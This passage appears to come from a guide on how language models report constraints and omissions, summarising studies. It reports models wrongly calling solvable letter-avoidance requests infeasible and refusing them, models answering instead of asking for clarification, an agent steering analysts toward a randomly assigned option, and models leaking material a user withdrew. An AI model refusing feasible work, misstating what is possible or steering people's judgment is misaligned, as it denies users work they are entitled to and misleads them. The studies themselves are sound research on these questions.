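Failures to avoid a forbidden letter, many of them on requests that could be met, provide indirect evidence. In 989 of 5,267 such failures (19%), the model said the request was infeasible and used the letter in its explanation. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro produced 840 of these replies. The three Llama models and Grok 4.1 produced none, and simply wrote text that contained the letter. Explaining the problem is more useful to a user than failing silently, but only if the problem is real, and these GPT models also refused many requests that had a solution.

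Models often answer when asking a question would serve the user better. Gupta, in *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, gave four models 400 prompts that were underspecified, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. Depending on the model, they produced substantive content when they should have asked, declined or deferred in 58.0% to 98.8% of cases. Adding an instruction to seek clarification reduced this only for GPT-4.1 mini. The models include small and older ones, and the rates combine all four kinds of prompt. The behaviour was still widespread in a revised analysis that ran each prompt in a fresh session.

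### How to disclose an omission

The strongest reason to disclose is that people tend to accept what a model gives them. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If experts so rarely depart from an agent's preference, they are unlikely to reverse a choice they don't know the agent made. The result also suggests that a flag may steer the user as much as inform them if it argues for the omitted item.

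Few models openly object to an instruction while still following it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested six models on 100 prompts that told them to suppress their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 complied while objecting on 17 prompts and refused on 8. GPT-5 complied while objecting on 5 and refused on 16. None of the other four models complied while objecting, and the only refusal among them was a single one by Gemini 2.5 Pro. An instruction to suppress reasoning is more contentious than a limit of three items, so these rates don't predict how often models would flag an omission from a list.

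A note about a constraint can break that constraint if it appears in the wrong place. In an audit of failed checks, Vasileva traced 3,721 failures to notes about compliance, such as a remark that an essay avoids the letter "j", which contains a "j". When a model excludes something, it can often say so without repeating the name, as in "I left out one restaurant, as you asked."

Notes inside a document can also reveal what the user wanted kept out. *Nothing to See Here* (2026) examines documents that models wrote after a user had withdrawn some of the material. In one scenario, the prompt quoted a policy, named an outside readership and stated which topics were authorised. Traces of the withdrawn items remained in 66.2% of the documents, often in remarks that cited the policy. When the prompt left out those details, the share fell to 26.1%. The same change had no consistent effect in two other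 scenarios, so shortening the prompt does not reliably solve the problem. It is safer for the model to mention the omission in the chat, outside the document that the user will send to others.

Output meant for software may have no space to mention omitted items. If a schema allows a list of three interactions and nothing else, the model can't mention a fourth without producing invalid output. A developer can solve this by adding a yes-or-no field for whether the list is incomplete and having the application show a warning when it is.
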